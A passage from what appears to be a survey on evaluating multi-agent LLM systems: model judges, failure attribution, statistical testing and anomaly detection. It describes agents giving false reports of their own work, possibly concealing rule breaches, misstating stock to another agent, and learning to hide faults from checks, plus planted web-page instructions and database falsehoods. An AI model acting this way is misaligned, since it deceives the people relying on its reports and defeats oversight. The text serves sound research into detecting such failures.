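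Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed the fault, because they all agreed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing an unedited replay with the original run and reporting how often the two match. Neither DoVer nor the similar methods they reviewed do this.

The final score was the same in all of these comparisons, so a tester could not have found the fault from it either. This matters for hidden failures because DoVer starts from failed runs and evaluates an edit mainly by whether the task succeeds. The laptop run already counts as a success, and it would still pass after the tester added encryption to event 2. To see whether the message mattered, the tester has to compare which laptop model Buyer orders before and after the edit.

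## How far can a language model be trusted to judge an interaction?

Many properties of an interaction depend on meaning and can't be checked by a fixed rule, so developers use a model judge. Suppose Reviewer asks Buyer whether the laptops are safe for staff who travel with client data, and Buyer replies that they are in stock. A monitor can detect that Buyer replied, but no fixed rule can determine whether the reply answers the question, or whether a summary preserves the meaning of a requirement.

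### How to set up a judge

A judge receives all or part of the log and a rubric, a written list of criteria. It must usually also give evidence and a verdict in a fixed form. For the laptop purchase, one criterion could be that Searcher's message to Buyer contains every requirement from event 1. The judge would quote each requirement and the words in event 2 that pass it on, then answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell". A program can read this verdict and check that the quotations occur in the log.

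Much of a rubric deals with borderline cases. When testing whether agents keep a rule under pressure, Mazumder and colleagues tell the judge to count a violation even if the agent voices doubts before breaking the rule, but not to count proposing a permitted alternative as one. The judge sees only the rule and one response, so the earlier conversation can't influence the verdict. A judge shown so little of the log would miss Buyer's early order.

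Checking the evidence prevents invented quotations, but the judge can still misread a real one. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a program that checked the format of a judge's answers and whether the messages it cited existed. The share of usable answers rose from 89% to 97%, but whether the judge found the right step changed in only three of 200 runs.

### Agreement with people

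Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. The plain share of matching verdicts can mislead, because two annotators who nearly always answer "no failure" will match most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the two agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance if each answered "yes" and "no" at random in their usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

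Cemri and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.77 between experts and the o1 judge that applied their MAST taxonomy. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the experts and the judge agreed 94% of the time. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced 74% agreement, as expected if both sides marked a failure mode as present about 15% of the time.

People also disagree when the definitions are vague. The three MAST annotators began with a kappa of 0.24 and reached 0.88 only after splitting, merging and rewording failure modes. The revised definitions therefore explain part of the higher agreement, and the judge's 0.77 depends on them too.

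Mazumder and colleagues report that their judges' agreement with people was 0.69 or higher, but their detailed results don't support this. The range that starts at 0.69 measures agreement between two people who labelled the same responses. GPT 4.1 mini's agreement with one of them was 0.69, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's was 0.60. They report no figure for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the judge in the main experiments.

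In one case, the two annotators disagreed about a data system that had to save its state at least every 30 seconds so that it would process each record exactly once. The agent saved the state every ten seconds but, to gain speed, let the last stage deliver some records twice. One annotator accepted the response because the interval was within the limit. The other counted a violation because duplicate records defeated the purpose of the rule, and that judgment became the official label.

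Kappa also doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. On 182 responses to rules, GPT 4.1 mini missed 19 violations and wrongly flagged four acceptable responses. The published agreement (87.4%) and kappa (0.625) imply that the person found 46 violations, so the judge caught only 27 of them, or 59%.

### When failures are rare

Suppose 5% of runs contain a certain fault, and a judge catches 80% of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 runs:

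| | Judge flags | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good runs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the judge's 135 alarms are correct, or about 30%. The judge classifies 89.5% of all runs correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would classify 95% correctly. Kappa is a better measure than accuracy here, because it is 0.39 for the first judge and 0 for the one that never flags anything.

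The same judge would look much better on a test set where half the runs were faulty, because 89% of its alarms would be right. About a quarter of the responses in Mazumder and colleagues' comparison with a person broke the rule, whereas the four models tested in the benchmark itself broke it in 0.9% to 10.1% of turns. At the error rates above, GPT 4.1 mini would catch about 12 of 20 violations in 1,000 turns and raise about 29 false alarms.

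Hidden failures can be common. Cao and colleagues found at least one violation in 27% to 78% of their successful customer-service runs. But any particular serious fault, such as a charge without consent, is usually much less common.

Judges look worse on a measure that gives rare failures more weight. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran MAST's original judge instructions with two other models on 851 of the MAST logs. They calculated F1 for each of the 14 failure modes and averaged the results. F1 is high only if a judge finds most of the failures and most of the failures it reports are real. The average was 0.131 for gpt-mini and 0.363 for gpt-5.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Several modes had fewer than 20 examples, so a few mistakes on these could lower the average considerably.

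These scores measure agreement with the published labels. Since the experts read far fewer than 851 logs, most of those labels probably came from the o1 judge, and some of the "errors" may be cases where o1 was wrong. The low scores still show that replacing the model can change the diagnosis even with the same instructions.

With Liu and colleagues' own instructions, gpt-mini averaged 0.173. Its average rose to 0.350 when they told it the team's topology, how often each failure had occurred in similar teams, and what such failures look like. The same information raised gpt-5.4's average only from 0.372 to 0.399. Past frequencies help a judge sort common failures, but they could also lead it to overlook one that was rare in the past.

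### Predicting an error one round ahead

Pitre and colleagues tested whether a judge could predict an error in a debate. After each round, GPT-4.1-mini read all the messages so far and answered yes or no to whether a certain error would begin in the next round. They compared it with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest's 40 inputs described how the agents' answers were divided, which agents had changed their answers, and how confident the agents said they were, but did not include the text of the messages.

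The table gives the ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the results for a simpler statistical model with three inputs: the round number, whether the agents disagreed, and how many different answers they had given.

| Error | Judge | Random forest | Three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Failure to resolve a disagreement | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
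| Failure to recover after an agent had no answer | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

For the first two errors, the judge performed close to chance. Its warnings about premature consensus were correct for 53% of debates, while never warning would have been correct for 56%. A simple rule that warned whenever an agent changed its answer did worse than chance (0.32 to 0.39), so the forest's advantage came from combining several signals.

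The comparison favours the forest in some ways. The forest learned from labelled debates, while the judge received only short definitions. The judge could also only answer yes or no, so it couldn't rank its warnings by strength, which lowers its ROC-AUC. The definition of an unresolved disagreement refers to how the debate is settled, so counting the agents' answers comes close to measuring the label itself. The labels came from another model, GPT-6 Luna, and two runs of this labelling agreed with a kappa of 0.62 for premature consensus. The results are a good reason to try simple counts before paying for a judge, but they are weak evidence of how well a current, larger model would predict these errors.

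### Finding the responsible agent and step

A developer who knows that a run failed still has to find out where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task built from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. The judge must name the decisive step and the agent that took it. The decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method for naming the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for naming the step was right in 14.2%.

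Newer models do much better on the same logs. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models found the exact step in 43% to 52% of the shorter logs, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of the longer ones, which average 29. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent most often, in 67% of the shorter logs and 82% of the longer ones. The percentages for the longer logs are consistent with a test set of only 28 logs, so small differences between models mean little. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results on 126 of the shorter logs, where GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found the exact step 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 12% for random guesses.

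Real runs can be far longer. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. Their best method, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact step in 24.1% of them and the responsible role in 51.1%. Always naming the role most often at fault in that type of task would have identified the responsible role in 40.3%. With GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3, the method found the step in 30% to 32% of a smaller sample.

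In one of these runs, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as the price of a two-night stay. A later check corrected a mistake in the budget for food and activities but left the hotel total unchanged. A judge that looks for the first visible error could easily pick the budget mistake and miss the hotel one.

People also find the task hard. When two annotators labelled the same run, they named the same role in 66.1% of cases and the same step in 40.3%. Their steps were more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Experts later settled the disagreements, so a judge could score above 40% on steps, but some of the answers marked wrong will be defensible. If the laptops lack encryption, one person could blame Searcher for omitting the requirement and another could blame Buyer for not asking about it.

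Planting the error avoids this dispute because the right answer is then known. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one mistake into a successful run and kept only if the result changed. But these logs average only 7.5 steps, and a planted mistake may stand out more than a natural one, so a model that scores well on them may not do as well on real failures.

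Hidden failures need a different definition of the decisive step, because the run has already succeeded and no correction can turn it from a failure into a success. The tester has to choose a requirement first, since the decisive step in the laptop log is event 3 for the approval rule but event 2 for the encryption requirement.

### Which remedies help?

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, compared several ways of supporting a judge on the 184 Who&When logs. DeFA, their own method, first maps which steps use information from which earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one log, an agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12, another overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The map leads from the total back to step 16. These are the results with the model GLM-5.2:

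| Method | What it adds | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reading | Nothing | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| AgentRx | A list of rule violations | 59.8% | 38.6% | 67.9% |
| DeepDebug | Cross-examination of the findings | 58.7% | 38.6% | 69.0% |
| CockpitHAT | A panel of model analysts | 63.6% | 42.9% | 65.2% |
| DeFA | A map of how steps depend on each other | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

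All four additions at least doubled how often the judge picked the exact step, but only DeFA clearly improved its choice of agent. The values in the last column barely change, so the additions mostly helped the judge choose between neighbouring steps. This helps software that repairs a step automatically much more than it helps a developer who would read the surrounding messages anyway.

**A second model can review the findings**, as in FLARE. In the example with 1,000 runs, suppose a reviewer re-examines the 135 alarms and makes errors at the same rate as the first judge but independently of it. It would confirm 32 of the 40 real faults and about 10 of the 95 false alarms, so roughly 77% of the remaining alarms would be right. But the two together would catch only 64% of the faults. The reviewer can't recover the ten faults that the first judge never flagged, and if the same ambiguous sentence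 misleads both models, it will confirm the false alarm.

Using a judge from another model family makes shared errors less likely, and would have removed the doubt about GPT-5 judging its own runs in Cao and colleagues' study. Mazumder and colleagues' two judges, from OpenAI and Google, agreed with each other slightly less (0.59) than either agreed with the person, so they can't have shared most of their mistakes. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that judges based on different models disagreed about detailed types of failure, even with the same inputs and definitions.

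Agreement between model families is weaker evidence than it seems, because models from different companies may have similar preferences. Zhao and colleagues had a related problem when studying which permissions an agent had but didn't need. For part of their data, a permission counted as unnecessary only if two models both labeled it that way. Either of those models would find every such permission by definition, so they tested a third model.

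A judge told that a run succeeded may overlook faults, and one told that it failed may flag a harmless step as a fault. Pitre and colleagues therefore withheld the outcome when they looked for errors in successful debates. None of these studies measured the effect by running the same judge with and without the outcome. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* suggests that giving the judge the correct answer can help it find the decisive step, because the judge can then detect an agent that is leading the team in the wrong direction. It therefore seems sensible to hide the outcome when asking whether anything went wrong, and to reveal it when asking where a known failure began.

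The log may reveal the outcome anyway. Buyer's message "ordered after approval" could persuade a judge that the procedure was followed. One precaution is to have the judge list where the order and the approval appear in the log before it sees that message.

Fixed rules can replace the judge on parts of the rubric. On Zhao and colleagues' question about permissions, a scanner with five simple rules reached an F1 of 0.648, compared with 0.695 for the third model as judge. A developer might still prefer the scanner because it takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same input. A rule can also be more lenient than a judge, as AgentLTL's grounding check was, so replacing one with the other may change what counts as a failure.

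For the laptop purchase, rules can detect the early order and Buyer's false report, so the judge only has to check whether event 2 preserves every requirement from event 1. If the judge flags encryption as missing, a person can confirm this by reading the two messages.

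## How is a verdict reached when every run differs?

A monitor or a model judge decides whether one log is acceptable. A company that wants to keep using the laptop team also needs to know how the next purchase will go, and the next log may look different even for the same request.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, asked four agents each of 200 questions ten times. The agents could search for documents, open them and answer. Over ten runs of the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions, and Llama 3.1 70B produced 4.2. Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, doesn't make the runs identical. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 runs on programming tasks and found that scores varied between repetitions even at temperature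 0. Rounding and the way servers group requests can change a word, after which the runs diverge.

One of their agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt but only 15.5% on all five attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 0.5% (0.344⁵). The agent must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. Similarly, an agent in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five repeats but only 12 every time.

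Suppose the laptop team orders too early in a fifth of its purchases. A single test run will miss the problem 80% of the time, and five runs will all miss it 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Repeating the run doesn't help if the score doesn't measure the fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that steady scores may only show that the scorer is consistent.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

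Instead of asking whether the team obeys a rule φ, a tester can ask whether it obeys φ often enough:

P(φ) ≥ θ,

where θ is the lowest acceptable rate. The monitor still decides whether each log breaks the rule, and the new verdict is about the team. θ doesn't excuse any particular early order.

In AgentAssay, Bhardwaj runs the agent n times, calculates the share p̂ of acceptable runs, and puts a Wilson interval around it:

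(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With z = 1.96, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above θ, "fail" if the whole interval is below θ, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The table shows this rule applied to 20 laptop runs with a required rate of 0.80.

| Runs that obey the approval rule | 95% interval | Verdict |
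|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 0.84 to 1.00 | Pass |
| 18 of 20 | 0.70 to 0.97 | Inconclusive |
| 13 of 20 | 0.43 to 0.82 | Inconclusive |
| 12 of 20 | 0.39 to 0.78 | Fail |

A team that obeys the rule in 18 of 20 runs appears to exceed the required rate, θ, but its true rate could be 0.75. With 20 runs, a team passes only if it obeys the rule in every run. More runs narrow the interval, so 63 of 70, which is also 90%, would pass. The tester needs more runs when θ is closer to the true rate. With θ = 0.85 and 90% of runs acceptable, 100 runs are inconclusive and 200 are enough.

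For a rule about spending money, θ should be close to 1, so testing takes many runs. A team that orders too early in 3% of purchases will get through 100 test runs without a violation about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so 100 clean runs can't rule out a violation rate of about 3%. In general, n clean runs can't rule out a rate of about 3/n, so showing that early orders happen less than once in 1,000 purchases takes about 3,000 clean runs. It would be easier to have the ordering software refuse any order without an approval.

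The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that the team doesn't change between them. Bhardwaj warns that a provider may reuse stored replies or update its model during the test. 20 runs of the same purchase reveal little about a different purchase. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, differences between tasks accounted for more than three times as much of the variance in scores as differences between repeats of the same task.

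### Comparing two sets of runs

A metamorphic relation compares a source run with a follow-up run, and both can vary randomly. Suppose the team buys Model A in 70% of runs and Model C in 30%, whatever the order of the quotes. The team will then choose different models in the source and follow-up runs 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A tester who compared only one pair of runs could easily conclude that the order matters when it doesn't.

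In their survey of metamorphic testing, Zheng and colleagues recommend repeating both runs and comparing the two distributions of results. The relation for the quotes becomes

P(Model A | original order) = P(Model A | reversed order).

Suppose the team chooses Model A in 14 of 20 runs with the original order and in 5 of 20 with the reversed order. Fisher's exact test calculates how often randomly dividing all 40 purchases into two groups of 20 would give a difference at least this large. The result is about 1%, so the order probably matters. If the counts were 11 and 8, the result would be 53%, and the difference could easily be chance.

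The second result wouldn't prove that the order has no effect. By Bhardwaj's formula for comparing two rates, a tester needs about 100 runs with each order to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50%.

*Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) also uses a threshold θ for relations. Its method generates random follow-up cases from one tax return and tests whether they satisfy the relation with probability at least θ. A tax program normally gives the same answer to the same return, so the randomness comes from the choice of cases. With agents, the tester also has to repeat each case, because the result can differ between runs.

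The tester must also choose a result that is stable when nothing is wrong. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. Between runs, the sequences of tools had an average similarity of 0.87 and the arguments 0.69, where 1 means identical. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so comparing the exact text would flag almost every pair of runs.

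Yagubyan found no significant link between the consistency of the arguments and correctness, and calls variation in them benign. That may be true when only the wording of a search query changes. But ignoring the arguments would be a mistake in the laptop example, because one of them is the model number that Buyer orders. It is better to compare a few specific facts, such as which model Buyer ordered and whether event 2 mentions encryption.

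### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

A tester who sets the number of runs in advance will often do more runs than necessary. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, updates a total after each run and stops once it reaches a limit.

Suppose the tester wants to know whether the laptop team obeys the approval rule in at least 90% of runs or in at most 80%. Each run changes the total by the logarithm of how much more likely its result is at 80% than at 90%:

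- A run that obeys the rule adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12.
- A run that breaks it adds ln(0.2/0.1) = +0.69.

The team passes when the total falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to 2.89. These limits keep the risk of failing a good team at about 5% and the risk of passing a bad one at about 10%. Twenty good runs in a row are enough to pass. After 18 good runs and two violations, the total is −0.73 and testing continues, because one violation cancels out about six good runs.

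If the true rate is either 90% or 80%, the test takes about 54 runs on average, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 100. Wald's limits account for checking the results after every run. A tester can't get the same saving by recalculating the Wilson interval after every run and stopping at the first "pass", because each extra check is another chance for a lucky streak to produce one.

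#### Many rules at once

Checking many rules also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Bhardwaj uses Holm's correction, which sorts the tests by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing is wrong. For these 20 tests, the smallest p-value is significant only if it is at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the next only if it is at most 0.05/19, and so on until one is above its threshold.

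The result for the reversed quotes had a p-value of 0.01. It would count as a violation if the tester had checked only that relation, but not if it were the smallest p-value among 20 relations. Correcting for the number of relations checked reduces false alarms but misses more real faults, so a tester with many relations needs more runs or a shorter list.

### What AgentAssay detected

Bhardwaj tested these methods in March 2026 with 7,605 runs of agents that handled online shopping, customer support and programming. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Besides counting passes, AgentAssay turns each log into a "behavioural fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and what the run cost. Hotelling's T² test then compares the average fingerprints of two groups of runs, allowing for how much each number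 normally varies.

| Method | New runs per comparison | Comparisons that reported a change |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, fixed number of runs | 100 | 0% |
| Pass or fail, sequential | 22 | 0% |
| Sequential with fingerprints | 20.3 | 86% |
| Full system, using recorded runs | 0 | 94% |

The sequential test needed 78% fewer runs than the fixed one, but this was in the easiest possible case, where every run passed. An unbroken series of passes always reaches the limit at the same point, so the test stopped after exactly 22 runs each time. When a team's true pass rate is near the required one, the reduction is closer to half.

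The 86% is harder to interpret. The pass rate was 100% throughout, so the pass-or-fail tests correctly detected no drop. Bhardwaj doesn't state what changed between the groups of runs that the fingerprints distinguished, and experiments with deliberately worsened agents were still "in preparation". Bhardwaj also gives no false alarm rate, which would require comparing two groups of runs from the same unchanged agent. The 86% is how often the test raised an alarm, but without a known change or such a control, nobody can tell how many of the alarms were justified.

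Other details add to the doubt. The report's text gives 79% and 98% where its table has 86% and 94%. The 250 comparisons with a fixed number of runs would have needed 25,000 runs, more than three times the study's total, so they must have reused runs many times. The table's last row is also misleading for anyone testing a new version, because detecting that it has become worse requires running it, as Bhardwaj acknowledges elsewhere in the report.

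Fingerprints could still reveal changes that a task-success metric misses, such as an agent that starts using twice as many tools, but they wouldn't reveal the early order. If Buyer and Reviewer swap events 3 and 4, the log has the same tools, number of steps and closing message, so its fingerprint stays the same.

### Past behaviour as an oracle

A fingerprint test uses earlier runs as its standard. Anomaly detection applies the same idea to single logs. A program learns what normal logs look like and flags those that differ, without hand-written rules.

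In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) built such a detector for teams of agents. For each application, they recorded over 2,000 normal runs and trained an autoencoder on them. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It learns to reconstruct normal logs well, so a large error suggests a log is unusual. One version uses figures such as running time and tool-call count, another uses the content of the agents' messages, and a third combines the two. The table shows the combined version's results with agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

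| Fault | Faulty runs flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% |
| Harmful or false content in the user's request | 84% | 24% |
| Invented facts | 65% | 12% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% |
| False information planted in a database | 61% | 65% |

The detector did best on the web page attack, which made agents follow one link after another and so produced obviously unusual logs. With the planted database entries, it flagged normal runs slightly more often than faulty ones. The version that reads only messages did better, flagging 71% of faulty runs and 28% of normal ones. Solomon and colleagues suggest that bias was hard to detect because it comes from the model's training, so biased and unbiased logs look alike.

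Solomon and colleagues tested three versions of the attack through the user's request and one version of each of the other four faults. Across these seven tests, the combined version of the method flagged an average of 77% of faulty runs and 27% of normal ones. Half of the test runs were faulty. If only 5% were, about one alarm in eight would be correct. The method also depends partly on labels, because Solomon and colleagues used known faulty runs to decide how large an error should trigger an alarm.

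#### A 96% result that depends on the labels

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report much better results in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. They recorded 4,275 runs of a team that answers questions about the stock market and 894 runs of a team that researches and writes. A detector that learned only from normal runs correctly classified 96% of the stock-market runs and 90% of the research and writing runs.

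The labels explain much of this success. A run counted as faulty if it departed from the path an expert expected, called any agent or tool more than once, or contained an error. The detector's inputs included the number of steps and tool calls, which nearly measure the second condition directly. Pathak and colleagues list missing details and lost context among the silent failures, but their labels cover neither, so the 96% doesn't show whether the detector would notice a missing encryption requirement. The faulty runs it missed were mostly short ones that took a wrong path without repeated calls or errors.

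The laptop run is of this kind, with only five events, no repetition and no error message. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied a related problem in 660 τ-bench runs by a single agent. In most failed runs, the agent stopped too early or handed the customer to a colleague, with a polite message and no error. They compared each run with a reference built from 64 successful runs. The table gives the ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

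| What the detector measures | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Distance from the text of successful runs | 0.55 |
| Repeated steps | 0.67 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Distance from the model's internal activity in successful runs | 0.79 |

Counting the steps worked better than comparing the text. The text comparison scored 0.81 when GPT-4o wrote the simulated customer's messages but 0.55 when another model wrote them, so its success depended partly on which model played the customer. The tested model's internal activity was the best signal, but a tester can record it only with access to the model's internals. On failures without a tool error, this signal scored only 0.62.

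### When the fault is a habit

Correct behaviour can be unusual. If Searcher finds a supplier that the team has never used, or Reviewer refuses a purchase for the first time, the log will differ from all earlier ones and the detector may flag it. A person can dismiss the false alarm after reading the log. A fault that occurs in every run is worse, because the detector doesn't flag it.

In Mehta's experiment, answers on which three runs agreed were right 87% to 88% of the time for three of the four models, 6 to 14 percentage points better than a single run. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning. But on 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent took nearly the same path every time and usually reached a wrong answer. Repetition couldn't reveal these errors, which made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. Both shares are somewhat too high because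 the scoring sometimes rejected a correct answer over its spelling, but Claude, the more consistent model, still had the larger share.

The choice of reference runs can make this worse. Naagarajan and Streif's reference contains the runs that ended with the right database, which suits their purpose of finding runs that miss the goal. It is the wrong reference for finding hidden failures. Cao and colleagues found that many τ-bench successes contain violations, and a detector trained on such runs would treat the violations as normal.

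If Searcher has left out the encryption requirement in every recorded purchase, the detector could flag the first message that includes it. A developer can reduce this risk by checking the recorded runs against every available rule, reading a random sample, and removing faulty runs before training. If the developer finds the omission and corrects Searcher's prompt, the old runs no longer reflect how the team behaves, and the detector may flag correct purchases until someone retrains it on new runs.

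## Which properties escape automatic checks?

Even a better program for automatic checks would miss some failures. The log may lack the evidence needed to tell, for example, whether Buyer knew that its report "ordered after approval" was false. People may not agree on a criterion, such as what makes a price fair. Or the check may change the behaviour it measures, because agents trained to pass it can learn to hide a fault instead of avoiding it.

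### Did Buyer lie?

The log proves that Buyer's report is false but not that Buyer lied, because lying means saying something one believes to be false, and the log doesn't record beliefs.

Researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s, when they tried to define standard languages for agents from different makers. Each message had a type, such as "inform" or "request", and the standards defined the types by the sender's state of mind. An agent could send "inform: it is raining" only if it believed it was raining.

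Munindar Singh objected that nobody can uniformly determine the beliefs and intentions of agents that different people have built in different ways. One program may keep a list called "beliefs" that contains the sentence "it is raining", but most programs have no such list. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a sender obeyed the rule. Singh proposed defining messages by the social commitments they create. If a supplier's agent offers laptops at 1,200 euros until Friday, it commits the supplier to sell at that price to a buyer who accepts by then. Anyone with the messages can check whether the supplier kept this commitment, whatever its agent believed.

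Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked when an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to such a definition. A year later, Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, kept a mental term, "knows", but defined it by the states of a program. A program's local state is its current position in the code together with the contents of its memory. Agent i knows φ if φ is true in every state that looks the same to it:

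Kᵢφ holds in state g if φ holds in every state g′ where agent i has the same local state as in g.

The rule for informing is then

□(informᵢ(φ) → Kᵢφ).

In Wooldridge's example, a program sets x to 5 and promises not to announce "x is greater than 6" until x is 7. It then adds 1 to x until x exceeds 6, and makes the announcement. Because x is one of the program's own variables, the program can always read its value, and we can prove from the code that both the promise and the announcement follow the rules.

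An agent can't "know" something false in this sense, because the actual state is always one of the states that look the same to it. So Buyer's false report breaks the rule, and nobody has to examine Buyer's beliefs to show this. A true report can also break the rule if Buyer writes it while Reviewer's approval is still in transit.

Even so, breaking the rule doesn't prove that Buyer lied. If Buyer's input contained the order and the approval in their true sequence, Buyer "knew" in Wooldridge's sense that its report was false. But a language model can overlook part of its input, so "knowing" in this sense means only that the information was available. Wooldridge's proofs also start from readable code, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers.

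"Buyer's report contradicts events 3 and 4" is enough for the manager who reads the report. The developer who has to fix the fault also needs to know whether Buyer was confused or concealing its breaches, because a clear timeline might help with confusion but not with concealment. A tester can vary the reason to conceal by telling Buyer in only half the runs that early orders lead to an investigation. If false reports are much more common in the runs with the warning, confusion alone doesn't explain them.

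Better records can also rule out some explanations. In one test in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, a team had to find out who won the 2026 football World Cup, and only one agent could reach the web. It told the others that its browsing tools didn't work, and the team failed. From the messages alone, this could have been a lie. The record of its actions shows that it called the built-in tool twice and the software rejected both calls. It never tried a command-line request, which worked for another agent in the same position. If a record leaves out an action, an honest agent can look dishonest, because a check that looks for the action behind each claim won't find it.

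### Agents that serve different people

The laptop team works for one company, which can read the whole log. The supplier may also have an agent, with its own instructions and records. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* covers more than 2,500 runs of this kind, using 2026 models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each agent represented a person or organisation, called its principal, and worked in its own container, an isolated software environment with private documents. The agents could interact only by exchanging messages.

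In one run, a shopper's agent asked a merchant's agent for eight tents. The merchant had 40, but its agent replied that it had two display units left and that the other six depended on a factory delivery. The shopper's agent then saw a carton of the same tents listed on a public shipping board, due to leave the warehouse well before the deadline. It asked for the stock figures but gave up when the merchant's agent refused.

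The shopper's log contains a contradiction but not the number 40. The merchant's log contains the number, but a monitor reading it can't tell whether the agent served the merchant badly by losing a sale or followed an instruction to make the tents seem scarce. Whether an act is loyal depends on the agent's instructions. An agent that keeps its client's lowest price secret is doing its job, but a compliance agent that withholds evidence of a breach is not.

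What one side can check therefore depends on the question:

| Question about the client's agent | What a check needs |
|---|---|
| Did it reveal a secret? | Its log and a list of secrets |
| Did it exceed its authority? | Its log and the limits the client set |
| Did the other agent deceive it? | The other side's records |
| Could it have got a better deal? | What the other side would have accepted |

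Asking the first question can reveal failures that outcome checks miss. After a service outage, a customer's agent and a vendor's agent agreed on compensation of $24,000. Their filings matched and passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent had disclosed the confidential cause of the outage. A model judge scored that agent's conduct 4 out of 10.

A seller's agent with a minimum price of $16,000 accepted the buyer's first offer of $17,400. The agent's files listed another term that would have increased the seller's gain, but the agent never raised it. The run scored 0.90. The seller could find the missed opportunity in those files, but could not learn from them whether the buyer would have agreed to the term.

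Testers can answer all four questions because they write the private files for both sides. In live use, companies are unlikely to exchange such files, but they could let an auditor they both trust read them. Companies can also choose a procedure that depends less on the agents' honesty. In the study's sealed-bid auctions, the item went to the highest authorised bid, so deceptive bidders lost to honest ones who bid their maximum.

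Leaving the checks to the agents worked badly. The study found no run in which an agent, unprompted, went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. The search was mostly automated and may have missed some cases, but such checks can't have been common.

### Information that nobody asked for

A monitor can find the lost encryption requirement by comparing events 1 and 2. Suppose instead that Reviewer's files contained a notice recalling Model A, but nobody asked Reviewer about it. No event mentions the recall, so the monitor has nothing to compare.

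*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes several failures that automatic checks missed. In one, an agent wrote a report on whether a property complied with local building rules. It noted that the rules themselves "were not furnished" and relied on a summary in another document. The only other agent in the run had the full text, but the first agent never contacted it. The report still met 91% of the grading criteria. Whether agents contacted each other depended mostly on the wording of the task. They did when the task said who held which document, and often didn't when they had only a directory of the other agents.

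A test that tells agents who holds each document can't show whether they would find that out on their own. The tester should leave the holders out of the task and compare the final report with the list of who holds what.

In live use nobody may have that list, but a rule can turn the omission into something a monitor can see. For example, an agent may report document d as missing only after asking every listed agent b for it:

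□∀d,b ((missing(d) ∧ listed(b)) → ◆asked(b,d)).

The author's log alone shows that the building-rules report breaks this rule. The rule has drawbacks: every missing document sets off a round of messages, and agents may not wait for the answers. In the study, the share of runs in which the lead agent filed its work before a reply arrived rose with team size.

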